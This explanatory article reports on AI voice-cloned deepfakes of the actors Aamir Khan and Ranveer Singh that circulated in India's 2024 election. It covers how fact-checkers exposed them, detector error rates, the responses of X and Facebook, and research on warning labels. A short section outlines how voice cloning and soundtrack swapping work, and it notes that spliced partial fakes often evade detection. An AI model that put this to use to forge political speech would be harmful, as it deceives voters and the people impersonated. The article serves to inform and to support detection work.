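# The fake Ranveer Singh video in India's 2024 election

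## The 2024 election and the Aamir Khan video that came first

In April 2024, as India began voting in a general election, two short videos spread online in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to attack Prime Minister Narendra Modi and ask people to vote for his opponents. Both men are leading actors in Bollywood, the Hindi-language film industry. The footage was real, but the speech was a voice clone, which software generates to sound like a particular person. Both videos were therefore deepfakes, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Khan's video appeared first and reworked a ten-year-old television promo. Singh's appeared some days later and reworked an interview he had given that month in the city of Varanasi. Reuters reporters Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya could not establish who had made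 either video, as they wrote in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*.

The election was for the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of India's parliament. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, announced the schedule for all 543 seats on 16 March (*Schedule of Elections*, 2024). The Model Code of Conduct, which sets rules for parties and candidates until an election ends, came into force with the announcement. Voting took place in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, and the results came on 4 June. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024) puts the number of voters at over 968 million. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) reports that 642 million turned out.

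Estimates of how many of them were online vary. Kalra and colleagues write that nearly 900 million people had internet access. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* gives 900 million as the number India would reach by 2025, and Dhanuraj and colleagues use a figure of 751.5 million. Reuters cited a survey in which the average Indian spent over three hours a day on social media.

Modi, in office since 2014, was seeking a third term for himself and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which campaigned on "Modi Ki Guarantee" (Modi's guarantee). The main opposition party, the Indian National Congress, campaigned on *nyay* (justice). Congress's *'Nyay Patra'* (2024) describes its manifesto, launched on 5 April, with five "pillars" of justice: for the young, women, farmers, workers, and *hissedari* (roughly, participation or a fair share). Both fake videos end with the Congress election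 symbol and a slogan asking viewers to vote for justice and for Congress.

The Election Commission's own practice partly explains why someone would fake a film star. For 2024 it appointed the actor Rajkummar Rao and the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar as "National Icons" to bring out young and urban voters, and it told the states to find local celebrities for the same job. Khan had worked on such campaigns himself, but only to encourage voting and never for a party, so an endorsement from him would have been news. A Facebook page called North East With Congress treated the video as a real endorsement. In a post quoted in Alt News' *Aamir Khan's TV programme clips doctored with voice cloning* (2024), the page praised Khan's courage and wrote that his stance "signifies a shift in Bollywood's narrative". Experts told the South China Morning Post that a cult of celebrity easily sways people without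 training in critical thinking, but this was an opinion rather than a measured effect. The political scientist Gilles Verniers told the Reuters Institute before the vote that social scientists were not yet measuring how deepfakes affect a campaign.

### Synthetic voices in the open

Parties released plenty of the synthetic speech in this election under their own names. Vijay Vasanth, the Congress candidate in Kanniyakumari, at India's southern tip, campaigned with an AI video of his father, H. Vasanthakumar, who held the seat until he died of Covid-19 in August 2020. The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father’s deepfake campaigning for him* describes the AI figure wearing a shawl in the party's colours, recalling his death, calling Vijay his heir and promising that Vijay will serve the constituency well. Vasanth's spokesperson told Reuters that the candidate's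 team had made the video.

The BJP posted a montage of Modi's achievements on its verified Instagram account. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) identifies the voice on the soundtrack as a synthetic copy of the late singer Mahendra Kapoor's. The song was an old patriotic one with new lyrics praising Modi, according to FairPlanet's *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*.

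Two things separate these clips from the Khan video. The campaign that stood to gain put its name to them, and the man whose voice it borrowed was dead, so no living person woke up to find himself on record with a political opinion he had never expressed. (That does not settle what anyone owes the dead. Kapoor could not agree to sing for Modi.)

Satire is harder to classify. New Lines Magazine reports that in February 2024 Congress posted an Instagram parody in which Modi's cloned voice sings altered lyrics to a viral song called "Chor", or "Thief". The BJP responded with a clip that put the face of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi on another opposition politician. Modi and Gandhi are both alive, and neither consented, but anyone watching could see that one party was making fun of another. The Khan video had no such cue and looked like an ordinary advertisement in which a real actor had agreed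 to appear.

The News Minute noted that the Model Code of Conduct then had no rule on deepfakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic-media firm in Rajasthan, told Index on Censorship that clients had asked him for fake recordings of rival candidates making mistakes in their speeches. He says he refused. Still, AI accounted for little of the false material that circulated during the campaign. Of the 258 fact checks that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking website, carried out from March to the end of May, only 12 concerned AI-generated images or video.

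### One crore becomes 15 lakh

Khan's footage came from *Satyamev Jayate* ("Truth Alone Triumphs"), a talk show about social problems that he hosted between 2012 and 2014. An episode from March 2014, "Kings Every Day", dealt with financial scams, taxes and what citizens should expect of their government. Alt News reports that almost ten minutes in, Khan brings on an expert from an independent think tank, and the two work out that if India divided its total wealth among its people, each would have a crore of rupees. Adhikari (2024) explains in *Clips of actor Aamir Khan slamming BJP, supporting Congress use deepfake audio* that this wealth included natural resources, land and infrastructure. In August 2016, the show's YouTube channel uploaded a 35-second promo that used the calculation as a teaser. Its title said that each Indian was entitled to one crore.

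Indians count large sums in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). At the exchange rate of April 2024, the promo's one crore rupees was worth about $120,000 and the fake's 15 lakh about $18,000. Someone who has a crore is a *crorepati*, and someone who has a lakh is a *lakhpati*. English translations of the fake tend to render *lakhpati* as "millionaire", which hides one of the changes. The table follows the translations by Adhikari and in Vasudha and Menon's *Aamir Khan Warning Against 'Jumlas'?* (2024).

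| | The promo | The fake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Anyone who thinks India is a poor country is wrong | The same |
| Every citizen is | a crorepati | a lakhpati |
| Everyone should have at least | 1 crore rupees | 15 lakh rupees |
| Question | You don't have it? Then where did your 1 crore go? | You don't have it? Then where did your 15 lakh go? |
| Ending | Find out this Sunday | Beware of *jumla* promises; vote for Congress |

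The forger only had to change the sum and the last line. The promo was already framed as an accusation that money owed to the viewer was missing, and it left the culprit unnamed until Sunday.

Most of the video's effect came from the new sum, because 15 lakh is a famous number in Indian politics. It goes back to a rally in Kanker, in the central state of Chhattisgarh, on 7 November 2013, when Modi was still the challenger. Modi told the crowd that crooks had hidden their money in foreign banks. If India brought it home, he said, "every poor Indian would get free of cost Rs 15 to Rs 20 lakhs", as translated in Usha (2019), *Did Modi Promise To Deposit Rs 15 Lakh In Every Account?*. The BJP's 2014 manifesto contained no such pledge. Usha, writing for BOOM, concludes that Modi never made the promise and was only conveying how much money was hidden.

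The arithmetic supports that reading. The Quint assumed that a quarter of the population, about 335 million people, was poor. It calculated that 15 lakh rupees for each of them would come to 502 trillion rupees, more than two and a half times India's GDP. The same article cites a retired management professor's estimate of Indian black money abroad, which was roughly an eighth of that total.

Congress politicians still treated it as a broken promise. Rahul Gandhi asked a Delhi rally in January 2015 whether people had got the money, and in 2017 he told another crowd that they had not received even 15 paise (0.15 rupees), Business Standard reported. When ABP News raised the remark in February 2015 with Amit Shah, then the BJP's president, he called it a *jumla* and said everyone knew that nobody would ever get cash. He seems to have meant a figure of speech, since he also called it a metaphor.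 Opponents took the word in its harsher sense, an empty promise, and have often taunted the party with it since, according to Scroll's *Mumbai Police file FIR after deepfake video shows actor Aamir Khan*.

BJP leaders deny that there was a promise, and the wording of the Kanker speech supports them, because the sentence about the money is conditional. But The Quint also points out that the party issued no clarification before the 2014 vote or immediately after winning it. In December 2018, Ramdas Athawale, a junior minister in Modi's government, was still telling reporters that people would get their 15 lakh "slowly", so voters have some excuse for remembering a promise. The dispute was familiar enough that the cloned voice could attack Modi without mentioning him or his party.

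### How fact-checkers took the clip apart

The earliest posts of the 15 lakh video that fact-checkers cite date from 15 April, and the first debunkings followed a day later. At BOOM, Hazel Gandhi (2024), in *Congress Functionaries Share AI Voice Clone Of Aamir Khan Targeting PM Modi*, started from the background music, recognised it as the score of *Satyamev Jayate*, and found the promo on the show's YouTube channel. The promo contains no party and no warning about jumlas. Other fact-checkers noticed first that Khan's lips did not match his words. (BOOM dates the episode to 26 March 2014, following the film database IMDb. That was a Wednesday, and the show went out on Sundays; its own channel uploaded the episode on Sunday 23 March.)

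Hazel Gandhi then ran the video through two detectors. Itisaar, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, classed the audio as an AI-generated voice swap, and contrails.ai classed the entire voice-over as a clone. The second result is more informative because the fake shares so many words with the promo that a forger could have kept Khan's real voice for the shared sentences and cloned only a few phrases. If that result is right, the forger generated the whole speech. A team under Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, separated the speech from the music and was also confident that the voice was fake. The team thought that someone had swapped the audio track without trying to match the mouth movements.

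Some tools gave less conclusive results. Vasudha and Menon report the findings of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a service that works with Indian fact-checkers. One audio detector, AI or Not, put the probability of AI-generated speech at only 60 percent. TrueMedia's detector rated the video "highly suspicious" but gave just 7 percent for a synthetic face, as one would expect if nobody had altered the face. The original promo matters more than any of these scores because it shows the same man in the same shot speaking different words, so the detectors only help to explain how the forger made the fake.

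Scroll gives the clip's length as 27 seconds, Kalra and colleagues as 30, and Adhikari as 31. Several copies were circulating, and some may have been trimmed.

BOOM's headline mentioned the people who shared the video. An X account under the name of Harish Meena, whom Adhikari identifies as a Congress member of Rajasthan's state assembly, posted it with the lines attributed to Khan as its caption. Hazel Gandhi also found it on the accounts of Nishant Agrawal and Mini Nagrare, a current and a former worker for the Indian Youth Congress, the party's youth wing, and on the Facebook account of Congress worker Rajiv Ghute. BOOM's evidence does not connect any of them with making the video or show that they knew it was fake.

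### The second Khan clip and the denial

Another fake video of Khan was already circulating, and its first known posts are slightly older. The North East With Congress page posted it on 12 April. Newschecker's *Viral video of Aamir Khan endorsing Congress is manipulated using AI* (2024) reports that the Chandigarh Youth Congress posted the 28-second video on its Facebook page the same day.

This one used a different *Satyamev Jayate* promo. In the original, Khan says the bad news is that he is coming back to spoil everyone's Sunday, and the good news is that he will do it only five times, on the five Sundays of March 2014. He holds up five fingers. In the fake, the cloned voice speaks of two kinds of guarantee. The bad news is another round of jumla promises, and the good news is "five nyay", so the five fingers now stand for the pillars of the Congress manifesto. The voice adds that the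 hand, the party's election symbol, will change things. Here too the forger had picked a clip whose structure and gesture suited the new text. Both fakes rework promos from the same show in the same way and end with the same slogan, which suggests a single maker or at least a shared template, though nobody has shown that.

Khan responded on 16 April through a spokesperson, whose statement appears in IANS's *Aamir Khan lodges FIR against Congress for alleged deep fake video*. The spokesperson said Khan had never endorsed a political party in his 35-year career and had instead put his efforts into the Election Commission's public awareness campaigns. The statement called the video fake and "totally untrue" and urged all Indians to vote. Khan's team also complained to the Mumbai police. IANS described the clip as a Congress advertisement and said the complaint was against the party, but Scroll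 reported that the police registered the case against an unidentified person.

The clips kept circulating after the denial. On 19 April, the first day of voting, NDTV's *Another Deepfake Of Aamir Khan Goes Viral On Polling Day* (2024) carried the news agency PTI's new debunking of the "five nyay" video. The same day, Ranveer Singh warned his friends on X to beware of deepfakes.

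## How the Ranveer Singh interview was altered and exposed

On 14 April 2024, Ranveer Singh and the actor Kriti Sanon headlined a fashion show in Varanasi by the designer Manish Malhotra, on the theme of the Banarasi sari. The show was part of a two-day event to promote the city's handicrafts and handlooms, according to *Ranveer, Kriti showcase heritage of Kashi as they turn showstoppers*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI (Asian News International). Varanasi, also called Kashi, is a centre of Hindu pilgrimage and silk weaving in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, and Modi represents it in parliament. Before the show, Singh, Sanon and Malhotra had prayed at the city's Kashi Vishwanath temple, a shrine to the god Shiva, and Singh described the visit on camera to ANI.

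The interview lasts 2 minutes 33 seconds in the version ANI posted on X. Singh spends the first half on the temple. He says that he has been a devotee of Shiva all his life, that he felt a special energy as the priest chanted, and that next time he wants to bring his mother and his wife. In the second half, he says he is happy with what he has seen because Modi's purpose was to celebrate the country's heritage. He adds that India is moving fast towards modernity but must not forget its roots, and ends with *vikas bhi, virasat bhi* ("development as well as heritage"), a slogan that ANI's headline credits to Modi. According to the Free Press Journal, Singh also told ANI that Modi had "absolutely changed the face of Kashi" in ten years. The forger had to turn this praise into an attack, unlike with Khan's promo, which was already an accusation.

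*Actor Ranveer Singh's video criticizing PM Modi is manipulated* (Adhikari, 2024), a Logically Facts fact-check, dates the visit to 16 April. But ANI posted the interview on X on 14 April, and its report the next day quotes Malhotra referring to "this Sunday", so the 14th must be right. Adhikari worked from a shorter YouTube cut that he dates to 16 April, which may explain the error.

### Four phrases

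The fake reuses about 36 seconds of the interview. Das (2024), in *Video Of Ranveer Singh Criticising PM Modi Is A Deepfake*, places this segment between 1:18 and 1:54, and Adhikari places it between 1:15 and 1:51. NewsMobile's *Fact Check* gives 2:18 to 2:52, but it used a longer ANI upload. Most fact-checkers say the whole fake lasts 42 seconds, and Kalra and colleagues say 41, which leaves five or six seconds for an end-card. The table follows the English translations by Das, Adhikari and Alt News.

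| Frame that the forger kept | How Singh went on | How the fake goes on |
|---|---|---|
| His aim was to celebrate... | our rich cultural heritage, our history, our legacy | our sad lives, our fear, our unemployment and inflation |
| India is heading at such speed towards... | modernity | an era of injustice |
| But we should never forget... | our roots and cultural heritage | to demand our development and justice |
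| That is why... | development as well as heritage | think and vote |

Newschecker printed both scripts in the original Hindi, which makes it possible to see which words the forger changed. Singh mixes English into his Hindi. The forger kept "purpose", "celebrate" and "speed" but replaced "history", "legacy", "modernity" and "roots" with Hindi words such as *berozgari* (unemployment), *mehngai* (rising prices) and *nyay* (justice). "Modernity" became *anyay kaal*, the "era of injustice", Congress's own label for Modi's ten years in office. Anyone who had followed the campaign would have recognised the party's vocabulary.

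The forger could not change how long Singh talked or where he put the emphasis, so the new speech had to fit the existing footage. Keeping the frame also helped with this, because each new phrase replaces an old one in the same place. Whatever Singh's face and hands did at "such speed" or "never forget" still accompanies those words in the fake.

The joins do show in the meaning. Nobody celebrates inflation, so the line only works as sarcasm, and Singh is not sarcastic anywhere else in the interview. The grammar slips as well. In Newschecker's transcript the voice says *hamari*, the feminine form of "our", before *jeevan* (life) and *vikas* (development), which are both masculine nouns. Singh had said *hamari* before "history" and "legacy", so the word may be left over from his sentence. (People make such mistakes in live speech too, so this is a hint at most.)

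The end card has the same party symbol and slogan as the Khan fakes. Before the slogan, a voice-over says, in Alt News's translation, that people who care for the country will vote for *nyay*.

The forger may have worked from a short clip instead of the full interview. Adhikari found a 56-second cut on YouTube, and the fake uses its first 36 seconds. If his date for the cut is right, ANI uploaded it one day before the Congress spokesperson Sujata Paul posted the fake on X.

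### How to clone a voice

To clone a voice, software reduces recordings of the person to a numerical profile of the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent, and a speech model then generates new sound to match the profile. *IndicSynth* (Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta, 2025) describes two ways of supplying the words. In text-to-speech, the user types a script and the model turns it into speech in the target's voice. In voice conversion, another person speaks the lines and the model replaces their voice with the target's. Sharma and colleagues used one publicly available model of each type to make about 206,000 Hindi clips in the voices of 101 people.

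*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems can copy a voice from only a few seconds of speech. For a film star, hours of recordings are public. To finish a video like this one, the forger replaces the original soundtrack with the new speech and shifts it until its pauses roughly match those in the picture. A more careful forger would also use software to redraw the mouth to fit the new words, but whoever made the Singh video seems to have skipped that step.

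Nobody has identified the tool. Das found the voice-over erratic, and NewsMobile thought it lacked the natural flow of speech. Software reading a typed script could produce those flaws, but so could poor voice conversion.

The method has stayed in use. BOOM's *The Deceptive AI Tracker* listed 247 debunked AI fakes by November 2026, 89 of them voice fakes, and many of its cases from 2025 combine real footage with a cloned voice. In one case from December 2025, someone added an AI voice track to a Sky News interview with a sister of the Pakistani politician Imran Khan, and Indian news media reported the altered interview as genuine.

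Fact-checkers' descriptions of the Singh audio seem to conflict. Adhikari writes that the forger changed "a few words from Singh's original audio", and Newschecker also describes added words. Contrails AI, the firm that tested the clip for BOOM, judged the audio to be a full clone but said the "frames appear to be entirely real". These descriptions are compatible if Adhikari is referring to the script rather than the sound. As with the Khan clip, the forger could have kept most of the words but generated the whole speech synthetically. That would probably also be less work than matching four synthetic phrases to the background noise of a news interview. However, Contrails AI's verdict comes from one automated test and does not rule out that a second or two of Singh's real voice remains.

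### The case against the clip

As with the Khan clip, the original recording is by far the best evidence. Newschecker found it by running a reverse image search on frames from the fake. The dates make it hard to argue that ANI doctored its own version to please the government, since that version was public on 14 April and the earliest post of the fake that Alt News cites is from 17 April. ANI's version is also longer, with the disputed half-minute in the middle of a continuous answer, and it is consistent with Singh's other praise for Modi that day.

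Das, Adhikari, Alt News and NewsMobile all noticed that the lips and sound do not match, which anyone can check without special tools. This is weaker evidence because ordinary video also slips out of sync when people copy and compress it. But Alt News reported the mismatch at several points in the clip, as one would expect if the forger replaced only some of the words. A simple delay would put the whole clip out of sync by the same amount.

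The detection tools add less to the evidence. Das ran the video through Itisaar, which BOOM had also used on the Khan clip, and it detected a voice clone, as did Contrails AI. The Quint's *Altered Video of Ranveer Singh Goes Viral as Him Campaigning For Congress* reports that a third tool, from the company Hive, classed the audio as manipulated.

### What a detector score is worth

A detector is a program trained on many examples of real and synthetic speech. It scores each new clip and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of real clips labeled fake but causes the detector to miss more fakes. Researchers therefore often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. A rate of zero is perfect, and 50 percent is no better than chance.

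Hindi is a hard case because most of the available training speech is English or Chinese. AASIST, an academic detector, has an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on a standard English test. Sharma and colleagues tried two versions of it, and one other detector trained on English, on their Hindi clones. The rates ran from 14.5 to 82 percent, depending on the detector and on the method of cloning. (A rate above 50 percent means that the detector tended to score the clones as more genuine than the real voices.)

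Part of the trouble is the speech the detectors were trained on. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, made fakes by passing real Indian speech through neural codecs, which are compression programs built into many newer speech generators. AASIST's accuracy fell from 94 percent on English to 48 percent on these fakes, then rose to 91 percent after the researchers trained it on Indian speech.

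Social media makes detection harder still, because platforms compress and re-encode uploads. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected fakes of public figures from seven platforms, the closest match to the Singh clip. Three detectors with error rates below 2 percent on laboratory English had rates of 37, 43 and 47 percent on the Hindi clips. In November 2026, Selvarajan and colleagues, whose company Neural Defend sells the detector they tested, did far better on the same collection, catching 79 percent of the Hindi fakes and wrongly flagging only 0.3 percent of the real Hindi speech. All these figures are rough because the Hindi sample is small.

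If a fact-checker thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and a detector with a 40 percent equal error rate flags it, the probability that it is fake rises only to 60 percent. With Neural Defend's Hindi figures, a flag raises it above 99 percent. But if the same system passes the clip as genuine, the probability that it is fake falls only to about 17 percent, because the system misses one Hindi fake in five. A good detector can therefore come close to proving that a clip is fake and still be poor at showing that one is genuine. Even a very low score doesn't help much, because across all languages in the collection, half of the fakes that Neural Defend's system missed scored below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

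Detection also depends on how much of the speech is synthetic. On a set of English recordings, the system caught nearly every fully synthetic clip, 27 percent of clips in which between a tenth and a quarter of the speech was synthetic, and 4 percent of those with less than a tenth. Someone who spliced a single false word into Singh's real voice would have had a fair chance of evading it. The 2024 tools all flagged the Singh clip, which is consistent with most or all of its sound being synthetic, but this is weak evidence because different detectors fail in different ways.

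None of these Hindi tests covered Itisaar, Contrails AI or Hive, so there is no error rate for their verdicts on the Singh video. These verdicts also don't identify who made a clip. Selvarajan and colleagues call a detector's score "one signal" in a wider review.

### A real clip called fake

*Deepfake Videos Can Cause Irreparable Harm* (Jain, 2024) reports a similar view from Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, which developed Itisaar. He said that week that it is easier to identify a deepfake than to prove that a video is not one. BOOM had just had to prove that a clip was not a deepfake.

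On 15 April, two days before Paul's post, the president of the Indian Youth Congress, Srinivas BV, posted a clip of Dinesh Lal Yadav, a BJP member of parliament known as Nirahua. Yadav was standing again in Azamgarh, in Uttar Pradesh. In the clip he argues that population growth causes unemployment, and says that Modi and Yogi Adityanath, the state's chief minister, have "stopped unemployment" by having no children. Amit Malviya, who ran the BJP's online operation, called the video fake and accused Congress of using deepfakes to mislead people. He said Yadav would seek a First Information Report (FIR), the document with which Indian police open a criminal case, against Srinivas. Alt News reported that Yadav said AI had cloned the sound and that anyone could see his lips were forming different words.

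The accusation was believable because three days earlier a Youth Congress branch had posted one of the Khan fakes. But Chatterjee (2024), in *Video Of BJP's Nirahua Is Not A Deepfake*, found the full interview on a local YouTube channel, Soul Up Hindi, which had uploaded it on 13 April. Yadav makes the remark about 11 and a half minutes in. The reporter, Santosh Kushwaha, confirmed that he conducted the interview and sent BOOM the raw file. He told The Quint that he filmed it at about three in the afternoon on the 13th. Itisaar also classed the video as real, but Kushwaha's file is much stronger evidence because detectors often miss fakes.

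The fact-checkers disagree on one detail, whether Srinivas's version was edited. Chatterjee found that it moved the remark about childlessness from the end of the argument to the front, while The Quint saw no cuts or alterations. If Chatterjee is right, Yadav could fairly have complained about the editing, but he said every word in the clip.

Yadav's false denial also shows that lip movements are weak evidence on their own, since he pointed to the same sign that fact-checkers correctly saw in the Singh video days later. His was not the only real footage called a deepfake that week. Jain reports that Gaurav Bhatia, a BJP spokesperson and lawyer, complained to the Delhi High Court about deepfakes that showed other lawyers beating him up. One of the videos he submitted was an unaltered 2019 recording of a clash between lawyers and police, which people had falsely linked to him.

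## How the videos spread and what X and Facebook did

Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with 16,000 followers on X, posted the Singh clip on 17 April 2024, a day after Khan's denial and two days before voting began. Kalra and colleagues report that the post had 438,000 views, 2,900 reshares and 8,700 likes by the afternoon of 20 April. They also report that the Khan and Singh videos together had more than half a million views across social media.

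Paul's post supplied about 88 percent of the views if the total was just over 500,000, and about 73 percent if it was closer to 600,000. That total includes every copy Reuters counted of both actors' videos. Most of the visible audience therefore came through one party official posting under her own name, rather than through many anonymous accounts.

If each of her followers had seen the post once, they would have accounted for less than 4 percent of its views. The rest must have come from reshares, X's recommendations, links elsewhere and repeat views. Some viewers were probably critics or fact-checkers, but the count does not separate them from admirers. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, not that someone watched all 42 seconds.

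Gandhi found that Congress workers had also shared the Khan clip earlier that week. People in and around the party therefore helped to spread both fakes, but that is not evidence that the party organised the sharing.

A small account reaching a large audience is fairly typical of AI fakes on X. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, identified through Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and other users rate them. About 7 percent of the posts contained AI-generated material. These posts came more often from accounts with few followers than other misleading posts did, and they were more likely to go viral. The sample includes only posts with a correction that users had rated helpful, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone.

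### A look-alike or a deepfake

Paul's caption read "Vote for Nyaya (Justice) Vote for Congress", according to the BOOM fact-check that NDTV republished. Paul did not say in the caption that the video was altered or acted.

Adhikari reported on 18 April that Paul had called the clip a "deep fake video" in the comments, but Paul told Reuters by phone that when she posted it she had thought the man was a look-alike of Singh. She said she knew X had marked the video as manipulated but did not want to delete it, and added that "it has creativity for sure".

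Both statements can be true. Paul may have taken the man for a look-alike on Wednesday and learned otherwise by Thursday. But in that case she knew by 18 April that the clip was a deepfake, and the post was still up on the 20th, after the first day of voting. Her comment was also a poor correction, since a reshare carries the caption and the video but not the replies underneath. (None of this shows that Paul made the clip or knew who did.)

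Even if the look-alike explanation were true, the post would still have broken X's rules. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) also covers genuine footage that a user presents with misleading information about who appears in it, so X could have labelled a video of an actor playing Singh if the post didn't disclose that.

Singh responded on Friday 19 April. The Free Press Journal's *Ranveer Singh REACTS To His Viral AI Video Criticising PM Modi* quotes his post on X as "Deepfake se bacho dostonnnn". He posted the same warning on Instagram, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn translates it as "Friends, beware of deepfakes". The message was light-hearted, with the word for "friends" drawn out on X, and it did not mention Modi or Congress or say which video was fake. His team took firmer action through a police complaint.

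### A label on X, deletions on Facebook

X put a "manipulated media" label on Paul's post and left it up. Its policy covers both labeling and removal. A post breaks the rule if it contains media that has been deceptively altered or shared and is likely to cause widespread public confusion or serious harm. The Singh clip easily meets the first condition, since the policy lists overdubbed audio and the use of AI to simulate a real person.

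X then bases the penalty on the likely harm. It removes posts that are likely to cause serious harm, such as violence, stalking, and voter suppression or intimidation. It may label posts that are less immediately dangerous but could still cause widespread confusion about a public issue. A false endorsement from a film star does not stop people from voting or scare them away from the polls, so a label was reasonable under the policy. Removal would also have been defensible, because X presents its list of harms as examples and says it will lean towards removal in borderline cases.

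Under its policy, X can label a post and also warn people before they share it, stop recommending it, or turn off likes, replies and reposts. X says it combines such measures "in most cases", but Reuters mentions only the label on Paul's post, and X did not answer the news agency's questions. Reuters also does not say when X added the label. If X added it on the first evening, most of the 438,000 views came with a warning, but hardly any did if X added it on Saturday morning.

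Corrections on X often come late. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined more than 150,000 pairs of Community Notes and the posts they corrected. For AI-generated videos, the median time until someone wrote a first note was 11.3 hours, compared with about 9 hours for real footage with a false caption. X then shows a note to everyone only after enough users with differing views have rated it helpful. Raters agreed that at least one note was helpful or unhelpful for only 36 percent of the posts with AI videos. Community Notes are separate from the label X put on Paul's post, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long that label took.

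Facebook deleted two videos that Reuters had flagged. It said it had "removed the videos" for violating its policies, but did not say which ones. Reuters still found another copy on the site. On X, at least 14 copies of the two videos were visible on the Saturday, although both companies had told the Mumbai police that they had taken down the Khan video.

Deleting a copy stops it from spreading but doesn't inform people who have already seen it. A label can inform anyone who returns to the post, but people can keep sharing the video. Neither does much about new uploads unless the company also searches for matching copies. The 14 copies on X suggest that the company's search, if it ran one, was incomplete.

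By Sunday 21 April, Paul's post was no longer visible. Hours earlier, Reuters had asked the head of Congress's social media team for comment and received no reply. The timing suggests the inquiry prompted the removal, but Reuters does not say whether Paul, the party or X took the post down.

### The audience nobody could count

Even if each view Reuters reported had come from a different voter, the two videos would have reached fewer than one in a thousand of the 642 million people who voted. Some viewers had surely already decided how to vote, and some may not have been in India. None of the reporters and fact-checkers who examined the videos measured an effect on anyone's vote.

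The true number of views may be higher than the Reuters total, because private messages have no public view count. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella (2026) collected 5.5 million WhatsApp messages from April to September 2024, donated by 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh. About 1 percent of all the messages and about 10 percent of the political videos carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag, which marks a message at least five forwards away from its original sender. Political videos were thus more likely than most messages to be forwarded many times, but nobody knows whether the Singh clip was.

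Labels added on X do not appear when a video is shared on WhatsApp. Garimella told Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, that 40 percent of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times. He said it kept spreading because WhatsApp has no real moderation.

The best-known estimate of how much of this material was AI-generated is about 1 percent of viral messages. It comes from *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), which used about two million WhatsApp messages from August to October 2023, mostly from private groups, donated by nearly 500 users in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers checked all 1,858 viral messages by hand and found AI-generated images or video in fewer than two dozen. They kept monitoring during the 2024 election and saw no significant spike.

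The reviewers could easily have missed a clip like Singh's because they looked mainly for visual signs such as odd textures and unnatural blending. The count also left out audio, which was the only synthetic part of the Singh interview. So the 1 percent figure, though a fair estimate for AI pictures, is a poor one for cloned voices over genuine footage.

Other evidence still suggests that deceptive deepfakes were uncommon. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including fact-checkers, journalists, political consultants and influencers, who had seen relatively few. People who made political content with AI mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Consultants have a reason to deny deceiving voters, but the fact-checkers, who had no such motive,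 described much the same thing. The Singh clip was an exception because its maker hid both the use of AI and their own identity.

On X, too, far more of the misleading videos that Chrysidis and colleagues classified were real footage in a false context (76 percent) than AI-generated (13 percent). But the AI videos' share of the most viral 1 percent of posts was on average 1.25 times their share overall. They drew more likes than replies or reshares, which the researchers interpreted as passive approval rather than debate.

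### What a warning can undo

Experiments give some idea of what X's label could have achieved. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a deepfake of a fictional official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 percent judged him guilty based on the video. Among those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1 percent still did. The figure was about 10 percent in a control group that saw a version with the confession obscured by noise. In a later experiment, with a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat, the figures were 87.5 percent without the warning and 56 percent with it.

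Some people did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In the first of the three experiments, 52 of the people who read the warning agreed that the video was fake, and more than half of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

Each of those four percentages comes from a small group of 34 to 56 people. Another problem, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, is that Carter exists only in the story, so a participant might reasonably have treated the video as part of the plot, fake or not. A viewer in India could look up what Ranveer Singh had really said. But everyone in the experiment was warned before watching, and many of Paul's viewers can't have been.

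Singh's own message was closer to another warning in the study, which only reminded people that deepfakes exist, although his followers could at least guess which clip he meant. The study's warning did not make people more likely to call the video fake. It made them less sure of Carter's guilt, but it also had this effect, to a smaller degree, on people who had watched a real video. General warnings may therefore make people trust genuine footage less. During that same week, a BJP candidate was dismissing a real interview as AI.

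A label may have even less effect when the message is an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages about public policy. Nearly 95 percent of participants who saw a label naming the author as AI or human believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. That makes sense, because the quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The Singh clip combined a celebrity endorsement with an argument about unemployment and prices. A viewer who learned that the voice was fake no longer had a reason to think Singh backed Congress, but could still be angry about those issues.

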